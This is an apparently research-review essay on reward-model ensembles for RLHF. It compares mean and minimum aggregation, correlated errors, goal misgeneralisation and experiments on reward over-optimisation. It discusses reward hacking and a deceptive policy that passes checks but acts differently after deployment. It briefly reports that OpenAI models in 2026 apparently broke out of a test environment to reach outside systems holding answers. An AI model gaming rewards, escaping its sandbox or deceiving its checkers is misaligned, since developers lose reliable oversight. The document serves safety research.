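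The difference grows with the amount of search. Among a million outputs, the largest overestimate is typically about 100 for a single member, 34 for the mean of five and 2.5 for the minimum. Averaging makes huge errors smaller, but the frequency of errors larger than x still falls off as 1/x³, compared with 1/x¹⁵ under the minimum. The √(log n) bound does not apply to such heavy-tailed errors, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* warns that even a correctly measured variance can make their risk look far too small.

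The drawback of taking the minimum is that it produces more underestimates. If large errors are equally common in both directions, the minimum underrates about five outputs in 1,000 by more than 10, five times as many as a single member does. Its overall variance may well be larger than the mean's. But optimisation steers the policy towards overrated outputs and away from underrated ones, so using the minimum makes the policy miss some good answers but avoid many bad ones.

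Even a rare shared error removes most of this advantage. Suppose that on one output in 100,000, all five members overrate the output by more than 10 for a common reason. The minimum's failure rate rises from one in 10¹⁵ to one in 100,000, while the mean's rises from four to five in 100,000. The mean then fails five times as often as the minimum, down from 40 billion times as often.

The mean should therefore work better when errors are frequent, moderate and about equally large everywhere. The minimum should work better when the dangerous errors are rare and large, when each one affects only some of the members, and when the policy searches hard enough to find them. Neither rule helps when all the members overrate an output. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse overall, but slightly better than the mean in best-of-n tests with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.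 They suggest that variance may be a bigger problem in that setting.

The minimum can also reduce shared error indirectly. If shared errors tend to be large on the same outputs as member-specific ones, the members disagree most where the shared error is likely to be worst, and the minimum lowers those scores most. With five members at ρ = 0.5, the average reduction is 1.16 standard deviations of the shared error, so a shared overestimate of two standard deviations would fall to 0.84. At ρ = 0.9, the average reduction is only 0.39 standard deviations. We cannot tell from the scores whether the two kinds of error are in fact large on the same outputs.

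### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

The effective number of members comes from the errors of pairs. For two members, pairs are all there is. If each overrates a fraction p of bad outputs, and ρ is now the correlation between being fooled and being fooled, a formula that Gorbett and colleagues use gives the chance that a bad output fools both:

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If each member errs 10% of the time (p = 10%), two members err together on 1% of cases when their errors are independent and on 5.5% when ρ = 0.5. The rate of shared errors depends on how often each member errs as well as on the correlation. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, pairs of models whose correlation averaged 0.26 were both wrong on 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs with a correlation of 0.36.

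With three or more members, the error rates and pairwise correlations no longer determine how often an output fools every member. Suppose a coin represents each of three members, and heads means that an output fools that member. The first two coins are fair and tossed independently, and the third is set to heads if they match and to tails if they differ. Any two of the three coins are independent, but all three show heads 1/4 of the time, compared with 1/8 for three fully independent coins. If the rule for the third coin is reversed, every pair is still independent, but the three coins never all show heads.

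Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the same two distributions to prove that no statistic computed from pairs can determine how often all members fail together, which is what matters for the minimum rule. An ensemble could have no correlation between any two members and still give a high minimum score to a quarter of the bad outputs.

Suppose, more realistically, that 1% of outputs fool all five members for a common reason, and each member is independently fooled by 10% of the rest. The correlation between any two members is only 0.08, and the formula for the effective number gives 3.8 out of 5. Still, just over 1% of outputs fool all five members, compared with about 0.0015% if their errors were independent and equally frequent. Best-of-n with 1,000 answers would include about ten outputs that fool every member, and adding members would never bring the rate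 below 1%.

Chen found signs of this pattern in answers to mathematics problems. All 67 language models in the study failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while two statistical models fitted to the pairwise results predicted 2.1% and 2.3%. The gap between the observed and predicted rates grew with the number of models, from nothing for a pair to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. The observed rate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The study tested models that answer questions, so its numbers do not carry over to reward models, but the proof still applies because it covers any set of right-or-wrong outcomes.

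For a reward model ensemble, the direct measurement would be the fraction of bad outputs that every member overrates by enough to matter. Researchers would have to sample outputs from an optimised policy and have a reliable outside judge score them.

### What a larger ensemble converges on

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens as an ensemble grows. Its theorem assumes that the members are independent products of one training process, such as runs with different seeds, and that the policy is optimal under a KL penalty. As the number of members increases, their mean score approaches the average score over all possible runs of that process. If this average equals the true reward, the true reward of a policy trained on the ensemble approaches that of the ideal policy, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over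 the square root of the number of members. If the average is biased, the policy approaches the one that is best for the biased reward.

Independent seeds therefore do not imply independent errors. Any average error from the shared pretrained weights and comparisons is part of the limit, so adding seeds does not remove it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues identify this error with the shared reward hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

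The constant in the square-root bound can also be very large, because errors in the score have an exponential effect on how often the policy produces an output. With scores between −1 and 1 and a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the constant is about 5 billion in the worst case the theorem allows. Real ensembles may do far better, but the theorem does not establish how many members are enough, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

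The theorem covers only the mean. As members are added, the minimum moves towards the lowest score that the training process can produce for each output, so it can succeed where the mean fails. If one run in ten scores a certain bad output correctly and the others overrate it, the mean stays too high however many members there are, but the minimum needs only one accurate run. An ensemble of five has a 41% chance of including at least one, and an ensemble of 22 has a 90% chance. The same probabilities apply to good answers that one run in ten underrates, so these become less likely to be chosen as the ensemble grows. Adding seeds doesn't help if no run scores the bad output correctly.

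### Tests on simulated and real reward models

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports a simulation and two small studies of trained reward models. The simulation drew true rewards and errors from normal distributions and covered 120 combinations of ensemble size (one to eight members), error correlation (0 to 0.9) and number of answers (2 to 32), with 50,000 prompts per combination. The average overestimate of the selected answer never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of true reward never exceeded 12% of its bound. These results are a check on the algebra and show how loose the bounds are, but they cannot show that real reward models behave this way, because the simulation drew its errors from the distribution the theory assumes.

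One of the studies measured the effective number of members in an ensemble of four reward models from three model families (two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral). The effective number was 1.56 on answers written by one small language model and 1.49 on answers written by another. The formula gives corresponding average correlations of 0.52 and 0.56. At those correlations, the effective number would stay below two however many similar members were added.

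Neither figure is exact, because the researchers measured errors against another reward model, built on Llama. Noise in that model would make the effective number look too low, and any biases it shares with the members would make the number look too high. Going from one member to four reduced the selected answer's overestimate by 33% and 46% on the two sets of answers, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. These comparisons used 200 test prompts and a single choice of four members, so they may partly reflect which models the researchers added.

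The other study compared aggregation rules on school mathematics problems, where an exact answer check replaced the noisy evaluator. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each problem, and each rule picked one. On the 120 test problems, the minimum picked a correct answer 13 times, the mean 12 times and the best single reward model 9 times. The 95% interval for the difference between the minimum and the mean runs from 1.7 percentage points in the mean's favour to 4.2 points in the minimum's. No rule was clearly better than the mean at picking correct answers, and the minimum inflated the scores of the selected answers more than the mean did. Across all the possible ensembles, however, having five members improved on having one by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

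The test was too small to separate the rules. The language model that wrote the answers got only about 3% of them right, and only 44 of the 120 problems had a correct answer among their 32, so every comparison rests on a few dozen problems. The optimisation was also weak. Best-of-32 is at most 2.5 nats from the starting policy, and an error that occurs once in 100,000 outputs would hardly ever appear. The minimum should have its largest advantage over the mean under much stronger optimisation, where such errors do appear, but this study did not test that.

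## The safety argument for diverse reward models, premise by premise

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character starts at the far left of a level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well trained agents handle levels they have not seen. Because the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that just goes right earn the same reward on every training level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin after training their agents. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

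Stuart Armstrong, who researches how AI systems extend concepts to new situations, gives a higher-stakes example. An AI trained on videos of happy people might conclude that it should make people happy, or make more videos of happy people. The second goal fits the training better, since videos are all the AI saw. Armstrong thinks the AI would be safer if it considered that its developers may have meant the first, and pursued both.

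Taking the minimum over several reward models is one way to do this. If one member learned to reward reaching the coin and another learned to reward going right, only a policy that did both would score well. The argument that this makes a policy safe has four premises:

1. The training data fit several reward functions that differ on new inputs.
2. Separate training runs find different ones, and at least one run is right wherever a mistake would matter.
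3. The minimum lets the member that is right block a bad output.
4. Some useful policy gets a good score from every member.

The guarantee behind the minimum rule requires that, for each bad output, at least one reward model in the ensemble does not overrate it, and that some good policy has a high minimum score. Together, the premises meet both requirements.

### An early version, with lava

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) built a worst-case planner of this kind before anyone applied the minimum to language models. In their example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She forgets to mention lava and tests the function only on maps without any. A robot that takes her reward function literally will drive through lava if that route is shorter.

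Their planner treats the written reward function as evidence of what the engineer wanted. A reward function here is a list of weights, one for each feature of the terrain. The planner assumes that an engineer who wants weights w will write down weights v with probability

P(v | w) ∝ e^(β · A(v, w))

where A(v, w) is the average reward, judged by w, of the routes that a robot following v would take on the training maps, and β expresses how good the engineer is at writing reward functions. No training route touches lava, so the lava weight has no effect on A. Every lava weight therefore stays as probable as it was at the start. The planner draws a set of weights from the resulting distribution and chooses the route whose lowest score across the set is highest. If three draws value lava at +2, 0 and −3, the minimum counts it as −3, and the robot goes round.

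On test maps with 5% lava, the planner entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward. This held even when the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements of each square. All methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The planner's candidate rewards vary because of its starting assumptions. If a lava weight is as likely to be negative as positive, five independent draws include at least one negative weight 97% of the time. Neural reward models have no list of weights whose spread the designer can choose, and their scores for unfamiliar outputs depend on how training turns out. Even with such a list, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method needs at least one candidate that reasonably approximates the true reward. They also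 assume that the engineer's mistakes are independent, and leave systematic mistakes to later work.

### Several reward functions fit the data

The best supported premise is that the data are consistent with more than one reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, so the goal could have been either the colour or the shape. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

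The number of candidates can be very large. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes images that show either two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could classify the images from the upper left curve of one zero, or from any of hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong argues that an AI can use unlabelled examples to learn which of these distinctions matter. If it later sees many images with a zero above a one, it needs to distinguish the top digit from the bottom one, but it can ignore the fragments.

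More varied training data can remove an ambiguity that developers know about. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made their agents much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins placed anywhere. In a maze, however, varying the goal's position within a corner was less effective, and agents kept relying on its location until the region where it could appear was quite large. Developers also have to know what to vary, and the engineer in the lava example left lava out of her maps because she didn't think of it.

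### Whether separate runs find the right one

The best argument for relying on ordinary training comes from Bayesian statistics. The posterior distribution gives each possible setting of a network's weights a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by how well it predicts the training data. Sampling from this distribution yields good solutions, so if there are many equally good ways to score an answer, a large enough sample should include them.

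Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argue that training a network several times from different random weights approximates Bayesian inference. Each run usually ends in a different basin, a region of weights with low loss, and networks from different basins tend to compute different functions. On a small regression problem, they compared 50 such networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but very accurate way of sampling the posterior. The ensemble's predictions were closer to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's than were those of variational inference, a common approximation that stays within one basin. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used 512 specialised processors to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern image and text classifiers. Ensembles again came closer than variational inference,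 but their predictions still differed from the posterior's.

On this view, developers need no special method to make reward models diverse. If "reach the coin" and "go right" are both good solutions, enough separate runs should produce both.

However, a faithful sample from the posterior can still consist almost entirely of one function. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) found that ordinary training reaches functions about as often as their posterior probability predicts, and that this probability is heavily concentrated on simple functions. Suppose "go right" is 99 times as probable as "reach the coin" before training. Both fit the training levels perfectly, so the data leave that ratio unchanged. Five perfect samples would then have only a 4.9% chance of including a model that rewards the coin, and raising that chance to 95% would take 299 samples. So Wilson and Izmailov can be right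 about sampling even if all five reward models make the same mistake.

Experiments on simple and complex features suggest how lopsided the ratio can be. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. Shuffling the digits between test images reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs did not change it, so the networks had learned nothing usable from the vehicles. Ensembles of independently trained networks did not solve the problem. On the paper's artificial datasets, networks relied on the simplest feature even when more complex ones predicted the label better.

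Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to make the bias visible, and features in real data rarely separate so cleanly. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) found a milder form of the bias on real photographs, where networks depended on only a few directions in the input. They made their models more varied by training each new one on features that earlier ones had not used, which is one of several ways to deliberately make ensemble members differ.

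Langosco and colleagues report that agents behaved consistently across random seeds in CoinRun. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels. When the coin was placed at random, the agent got it in 59% of levels, compared with 56% for a baseline agent, and did not seek it out.

These agents are policies, not reward models, but each also contains a critic, which predicts future reward from what is on the screen. The critic in Langosco and colleagues' agent gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the highest when the character touched the end wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the character went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had thus learned "reach the wall" and the policy "go right", and neither goal involved the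 coin. A minimum over two reward models with those goals would also be unaffected by the coin.

A better approximation to the posterior might not help on unfamiliar inputs either. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks sampled accurately from the posterior did surprisingly badly when the test data differed from the training data. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that ensembles of Bayesian networks, which also sample around each solution, did better than plain ensembles on unfamiliar data but worse on familiar data.

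Language models may learn the intended reward more easily than agents that learn a game from pixels, because pretraining may already have given them a concept of happy people. Armstrong told AXRP that, for an AI with a good model of the world, "real people are happy" should be only somewhat less natural as an explanation of the videos than "these are videos of happy people", and far more natural than anything about stock prices. He said he believed this strongly but had not proved it.

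However, most reward model ensembles share one pretrained model, so their members do not start from different random weights. Wilson and Izmailov's argument depends on training runs reaching different basins. They note that networks from a single basin typically behave very similarly, and members that start from almost the same point may well end up in the same basin. Varying the pretraining seed would bring an ensemble closer to the ones they describe.

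Mistakes by the raters are a separate problem, because every member learns from them. Suppose raters sometimes label staged happiness as real. A reward function that tracks how happy people look predicts those labels correctly, while one that tracks real happiness does not. If both predict labels with 90% confidence, each such mistake makes the wrong function nine times as probable relative to the right one. Ten mistakes multiply the ratio by about 3.5 billion. More data of the same kind makes the problem worse, and so does a more faithful sample of the posterior. A member that happened to learn the right function would also look less accurate on test comparisons from the same raters, so developers who kept only their most accurate members might discard it.

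### A veto for every member

In the lava example, a single draw that scores lava correctly is enough to keep the robot out. But a single draw that mistakenly scores something too low can also keep the robot away from it, just as a faulty ensemble member can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" as well as lava, because both are missing from the training maps.

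The veto also depends on which outcome is assigned zero reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, each of which every sampled reward function had to value at zero. With the starting position as the reference, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. They got the best results with the average features of the training routes, which made familiar behaviour the default. They attribute this to their test maps being similar to the training maps, so that a familiar kind of route was usually available. A policy in a very different situation might have no familiar option that is also safe.

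### Whether any useful policy remains

Satisfying a mistaken member can take little effort. In Armstrong's example, suppose an AI has 100 units of effort, and a point of real happiness takes ten units while a point of happy videos takes one. An AI that maximises the average of the two scores puts all its effort into videos and produces no happiness. One that maximises the minimum produces 9.1 points of each, so people get 91% of the happiness that all 100 units could have produced.

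Other combinations of goals don't allow this compromise. In the ordinary version of CoinRun, the level ends when the character takes the coin, so if the coin is halfway along, a character that takes it immediately never reaches the right-hand end. To earn reward from both models, it must run to the end first and then come back for the coin, if the level allows that. Whether the minimum rewards this detour depends on when it is applied. Suppose one model gives a point for reaching the end and the other gives a point for taking the coin. The detour earns 1 from each model over the whole level, so the minimum of the totals is 1. But the two points come at different times, so if the minimum is taken at each moment, it is always 0, and the detour scores no better than standing still.

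*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension of the lava work, lists both the moment-by-moment minimum and the whole-route minimum as ways to plan cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the moment-by-moment minimum much more reliable at avoiding lava. For each kind of terrain, it needs at least one draw that is right about that terrain, while the whole-route minimum needs a single draw that is right about all of them. The moment-by-moment minimum therefore makes better use of partly correct members, but it is also more likely to reject every useful policy. The choice does not arise when reward models score only complete answers, but it would for long tasks with a score at every step.

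Adding varied members makes the ensemble more restrictive. Suppose each member independently accepts 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. An ensemble of five unanimously accepts 59% of the good outputs and about 0.03% of the bad ones. An ensemble of 20 accepts almost none of the bad outputs, but only 12% of the good ones. Changing the seed, or pushing members apart without regard to quality, does nothing to ensure that they still agree about the good outputs.

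In *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, Armstrong proposes training an agent to avoid side effects by having it learn what normally happens in its surroundings. He predicts that the agent will at first be "far too conservative", and that researchers will then have to relax it without losing the safe behaviour. One danger he mentions is an AI surgeon that hurts its patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level.

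Another possibility is to let the policy stop and ask for help. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* compares a cautious AI to a human assistant who, when torn, does only what is clearly good in all respects, or better still asks for help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. Christiano and colleagues used their ensemble similarly in 2017, asking people to compare the pairs of clips on which the reward predictors disagreed most. Asking makes the fourth premise less demanding, since the policy no longer needs an action that every member scores well. But a person has to be available to answer, and if all the members share a mistake, they won't disagree about it and the policy won't ask.

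An impossible standard can encourage reward hacking if the policy gets no reward for stopping, because only exploits can then score well. In 2026, OpenAI models that apparently lacked the files they needed for a task broke out of their test environment and into outside systems that might have held the answers. Developers could let a policy report that a task is impossible, require evidence that a separate system can check, and reward the policy for accurately estimating whether the report will be upheld.

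### Reward models held back as checks

Developers could train the policy on one reward model and hold the others back as validators, much as statisticians hold back data to detect overfitting. The validators would be trained on the same human ratings, but with different starting weights, architectures or sizes. If they rate the policy's plan badly, the policy has to start again or return to an earlier version. Developers could judge the plan by majority vote, a weighted average or the lowest score. They would hope that the validators don't share the quirks that the policy exploits in its own reward model.

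Each verdict gives the policy some information about the validators, and repeated attempts amount to optimisation against them. If one plan in 100 passes, keeping only the plans that pass shifts the policy's output distribution by a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is as much as picking the best of about 270 answers. If the validators accept 1% of bad plans, a policy that produces only bad plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted within 100 attempts.

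Validators can also share the errors of the reward model used for training, which makes the policy look safer than it is. Using different datasets and architectures should reduce these shared errors, both for validators and for ensemble members. No set of validators can catch a deceptive policy that submits good plans during checks and acts differently after deployment. The minimum rule has the same limitation, because reward models can score only the behaviour they are given.

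A more basic objection is that the comparison with overfitting sets the wrong goal. Validators test whether the policy's plans would get good ratings from people like the original raters, but those people may be mistaken or may not have considered the new situation. Developers want the AI to extend human judgements in ways that people would endorse on reflection. Checking an AI's predictions against fresh human answers is still sensible, since an AI that fails is unlikely to do better on harder questions, but passing the check does not show that its values will extend well.

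The OpenAI break-in adds a reason for doubt. Validators work best against exploits that are specific to one network, but stealing the answers is a simple strategy that works on many tasks. A reward model that is given only the answer will score a correct one highly however the policy got it, and so would a second reward model with a different seed. To detect the theft, an ensemble member needs different information, such as a record of what the policy did.

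The policy also has an advantage over its reward models, because it can try outputs against them almost without limit, while they are trained on a limited supply of human judgements. Developers can still make exploitation harder by using reward models with different data and training histories, choosing at random which ones score each attempt, and testing for a growing list of past exploits. Because the policy and its reward models could still develop the same blind spot, developers would also have to send a random sample of the outputs that every reward model approves to a more expensive audit.

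## How policies trained against the minimum have behaved

In 2023, Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test on language models. They optimised policies against the minimum, the mean, the mean minus a variance penalty, and each reward model alone, and tracked how a much larger evaluator model scored the results as optimisation went on.

### Five reward models from one pretrained model

Coste and colleagues used models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. They first trained the policy and reward models on 10,000 example answers to instructions. The policy then wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the evaluator, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, picked the better one. In one version of the dataset, they flipped 25% of these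 choices at random to imitate disagreement among human judges.

Each ensemble had five members, each trained for five passes over the same comparisons and differing only in their fine-tuning seed. Coste and colleagues decided against giving each member a different share of the data because reward models trained on less data had a higher validation loss (the error on comparisons held back from training).

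### Best-of-n

With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the evaluator's score never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy. At 12,500 answers, the ensembles' scores were above the average for single reward models by up to about 30% with noise-free labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels (the paper's abstract gives the largest gain as 70%).

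Those percentages compare ensembles with single reward models. Optimising the mean also produced gains of this kind, so the percentages don't measure what the minimum adds. They also depend on where the evaluator's scale has its zero, which preference comparisons do not fix. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is 75%, but after adding 1 to every score it is a rise from 1.4 to 1.7, or 21%.

Win rates avoid that problem. With 44-million-parameter reward models and noisy labels, the evaluator preferred answers from the policy trained against the minimum to answers from one trained against a single reward model on 58.3% of prompts. The figure was 57.8% for the mean and 58.2% for the variance penalty. These differences are smaller than the variation between single reward models, so the three rules did equally well on this measure.

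The test without noise was also weak, because Coste and colleagues found over-optimisation hard to produce with the number of answers they could sample. Some single reward models were still over-optimised, but validation loss did not predict which ones, and the model with the highest loss was not among them. All five had the same data and settings, so the seed alone was enough to change whether a reward model was over-optimised.

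### Reinforcement learning

The rules differed more clearly under reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 training steps with no KL penalty, policies trained on the minimum or the variance penalty over-optimised less than the others and finished with better scores, but they still over-optimised. Adding a KL penalty of weight 0.01 stopped the over-optimisation without noticeably lowering the final score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably.

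The minimum and the variance penalty had their clearest advantage over the mean when the reward models were smallest. With reward models of 7 million parameters trained on noisy labels, the policy trained on the mean won 50.8% of comparisons against policies trained on single reward models, barely above chance. The policy trained on the minimum won 57.9%, and the one trained with the variance penalty won 59.0%. The spread around each figure is between three and four percentage points.

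In a longer run of 10,000 steps with the small KL penalty, the ensembles' scores stayed close to their best, and Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles remove the need to stop training early. But a KL penalty gives training a fixed optimum, and a policy close to that optimum changes little with further training. Lowering the penalty would be a harder test than adding steps, and over-optimisation returned when the penalty was removed. For their main comparison, Coste and colleagues also used the penalty weight that gave each method its best final score from the evaluator, which developers without an evaluator cannot do.

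Adding a fourth member to the ensemble improved results noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little. Ensembles still helped with larger reward models, with more data, and even when the reward models were about as large as the policy.

The published sample answers suggest that training on the minimum reduced repetition but did not prevent factual errors. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on one reward model wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The policy trained on the minimum gave a more varied answer, but it placed the airport 43 miles away (the real distance is about 14) and listed a Californian aquarium among the nearby attractions. A reward model with 44 million parameters probably cannot check such facts, in which case none of the five would have marked the answer down.

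### Disagreement during training

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the members disagreed as the policy trained. Without label noise, the variance of the scores almost tripled when the policy optimised the mean, and rose much less under the variance penalty. With label noise, the variance started much higher, then grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimised the mean but only about 20% under a variance penalty of weight 0.1.

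So a policy trained on the mean drifts towards answers on which the members disagree. Fine-tuning seeds must therefore produce some member-specific error, which the mean lets the policy exploit. The small increase under the variance penalty is less informative, because that objective directly rewards low variance. The evaluator's score also ended higher, which is better evidence. These measurements do not cover the minimum, although it should also steer the policy away from disagreement.

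The penalty worked over a wide range of weights, which is somewhat surprising because five scores give only a rough estimate of variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* puts the typical error of such an estimate at 71% if the scores follow a normal distribution. Much of that error should average out over thousands of training answers.

### Random label noise and human mistakes

The same evaluator supplied the labels and judged the results, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the test did not include the mistakes that human raters share.

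The artificial noise is also of a kind that ensembles handle well. Suppose the evaluator prefers answer A to answer B with probability p. After a quarter of the labels are flipped, A wins with probability

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

which is above one half whenever p is. An answer that always won now wins 75% of the time, so its lead in score shrinks to log 3, or 1.1, but it keeps the lead. With unlimited data, the noise would not make a worse answer look better. The damage comes from chance, through which labels happened to flip and how each training run fitted them. All five members saw the same flipped labels, but each fitted them a little differently, and combining the scores can remove some of that difference.

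A bias that raters share is different, because more data only makes every ensemble member more confident in the wrong ranking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* similarly says that cautious rules help most under label noise. Coste and colleagues leave open whether their gains would extend to other datasets and larger models, or to training in which people keep supplying new comparisons as the policy changes.

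### Several heads on one network

Holding several reward models in memory during reinforcement learning is expensive when each has billions of parameters. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tried a cheaper version in which all the members share one network. The network turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the features f(x, y). Each member is a scalar head with its own weights wᵢ, and the policy trains on

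m(x, y) = min { w₁ · f(x, y), w₂ · f(x, y), w₃ · f(x, y) }

They compared three heads, three separate reward models and a single reward model. The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the evaluator had 6.7 billion, all from the OPT family. Under the single reward model, the evaluator's score rose and then fell. The three heads and the three separate models both did better, with similar scores. The heads needed only one pass through the comparisons, while the separate models had three.

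This result may mean that three heads are diverse enough, or that three separate models fine-tuned from one pretrained network are hardly more diverse than three heads. If the shared network gives two answers the same features, every head must score them equally, so a failure of that network affects all the heads. Ahmed and colleagues did not test the mean, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from taking the minimum. Their evaluator was a larger model from the same family as the reward models and may have made some of the same errors.

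Ahmed and colleagues used three members because they understood Coste and colleagues to have found no benefit from a fourth or fifth. The fourth had in fact helped noticeably, so the ensemble of separate models may not have been at its best. They also discuss a less encouraging result from Gleave and Irving (2022), where heads on a shared network improved calibration but gave uncertainty estimates that were only weakly related to actual errors. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the task, since Gleave and Irving studied summaries and their own experiments used answers to open-ended instructions.

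### Mixing the minimum with a trusted score

Yan and colleagues trained a larger policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a reward model with five heads. Each comparison trains one head chosen at random, so every head sees 20% of the data. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single score. For each answer, they trust the score from the head with the smallest standard deviation, and they train the policy on a weighted sum of that score and the minimum across the heads.

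The five heads learn from the human choices through an ordinary reward model, which is trained first and gives a probability p that the preferred answer in each pair should win. Each head then learns to score the preferred answer at α(p − ½) and the other at −α(p − ½), where α sets the scale. The two targets sum to zero, which helps give all the heads a common zero. But any systematic error in the first model passes to all five heads, because they all imitate it.

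Yan and colleagues trained one policy for each of six weightings and tested it on 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. Fifteen of these are scored as accuracy. Averaging the accuracies they publish gives these percentages, compared with 62.8% for the starting model:

| Weight on the trusted score | 0 (minimum only) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 (trusted score only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
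| After 200 steps | 63.1 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| After 800 steps | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 63.0 |

The mixtures were ahead at first, but the minimum alone had caught up after 800 steps. This counts against the argument that training on the worst case alone leads to mediocre results. The largest difference was on school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 33.2% to 35.7% under the minimum and fell to 31.5% under the trusted score. Most of the other differences are small, and the figures have no error bars.

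A policy trained on the average of the five heads did worse than one trained on the minimum and tended to decline after 800 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did slightly worse than the mean. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain why their results disagree, including how the ensemble members were made and what counted as success. Benchmarks with fixed answers are also poor at detecting reward hacking, since a policy can pad its everyday answers without losing accuracy on a multiple-choice test.

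In another experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced the heads' scores with random numbers. Training on a single random score damaged the policy most, a constant score damaged it least, and the minimum of the random scores was in between. They take this as support for using the minimum when reward models fail completely. But the lowest of five independent normal scores has a standard deviation of 0.67, against 1 for a single score, so the minimum is less noisy. The mean of five would have a standard deviation of 0.45, so by the same logic it should do even less damage.

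Yan and colleagues accept that their method cannot prevent reward hacking on prompts where all the heads make similar errors.

### When caution costs too much

Some forms of pessimistic training produce worse policies than ordinary training. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a policy on the worst reward function within a fixed distance δ of a single learned reward model. It reached a peak evaluator score of 0.79, while ordinary PPO reached 1.20.

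A short calculation suggests why. Suppose an opponent can lower the scores of the answers to a prompt by δ in total. The most damaging choice is to spend it all on the answer that the policy gives most often, so the worst case is

average score − δ · (probability of the most common answer)

This penalises the policy for favouring any answer, including the best. With three answers scored 2, 1 and 0 and δ = 2, the cautious policy gives the first two equally often, although the first scores twice as high as the second.

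Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst regret, which is the gap between the policy and the best policy for the same altered scores. In the example, their policy gives the top answer 75% of the time and the second answer 25%. In their experiments, this method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a common alternative to PPO.

An ensemble minimum is a narrower kind of worst case, because it takes nothing off an answer that all the members score alike.

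Another way to use disagreement is to restrict how far the policy moves. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, multiply the KL cost of changing an answer's probability by the variance of its scores. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · e^(r/(b·σ²))

where r is the estimated reward, σ² its variance and b a constant. In a simulation with very unequal variances, this reduced the standard deviation of the policy's true reward from 0.13 to 0.04 and left the average at about 4.64. The policy became more predictable but no better on average.

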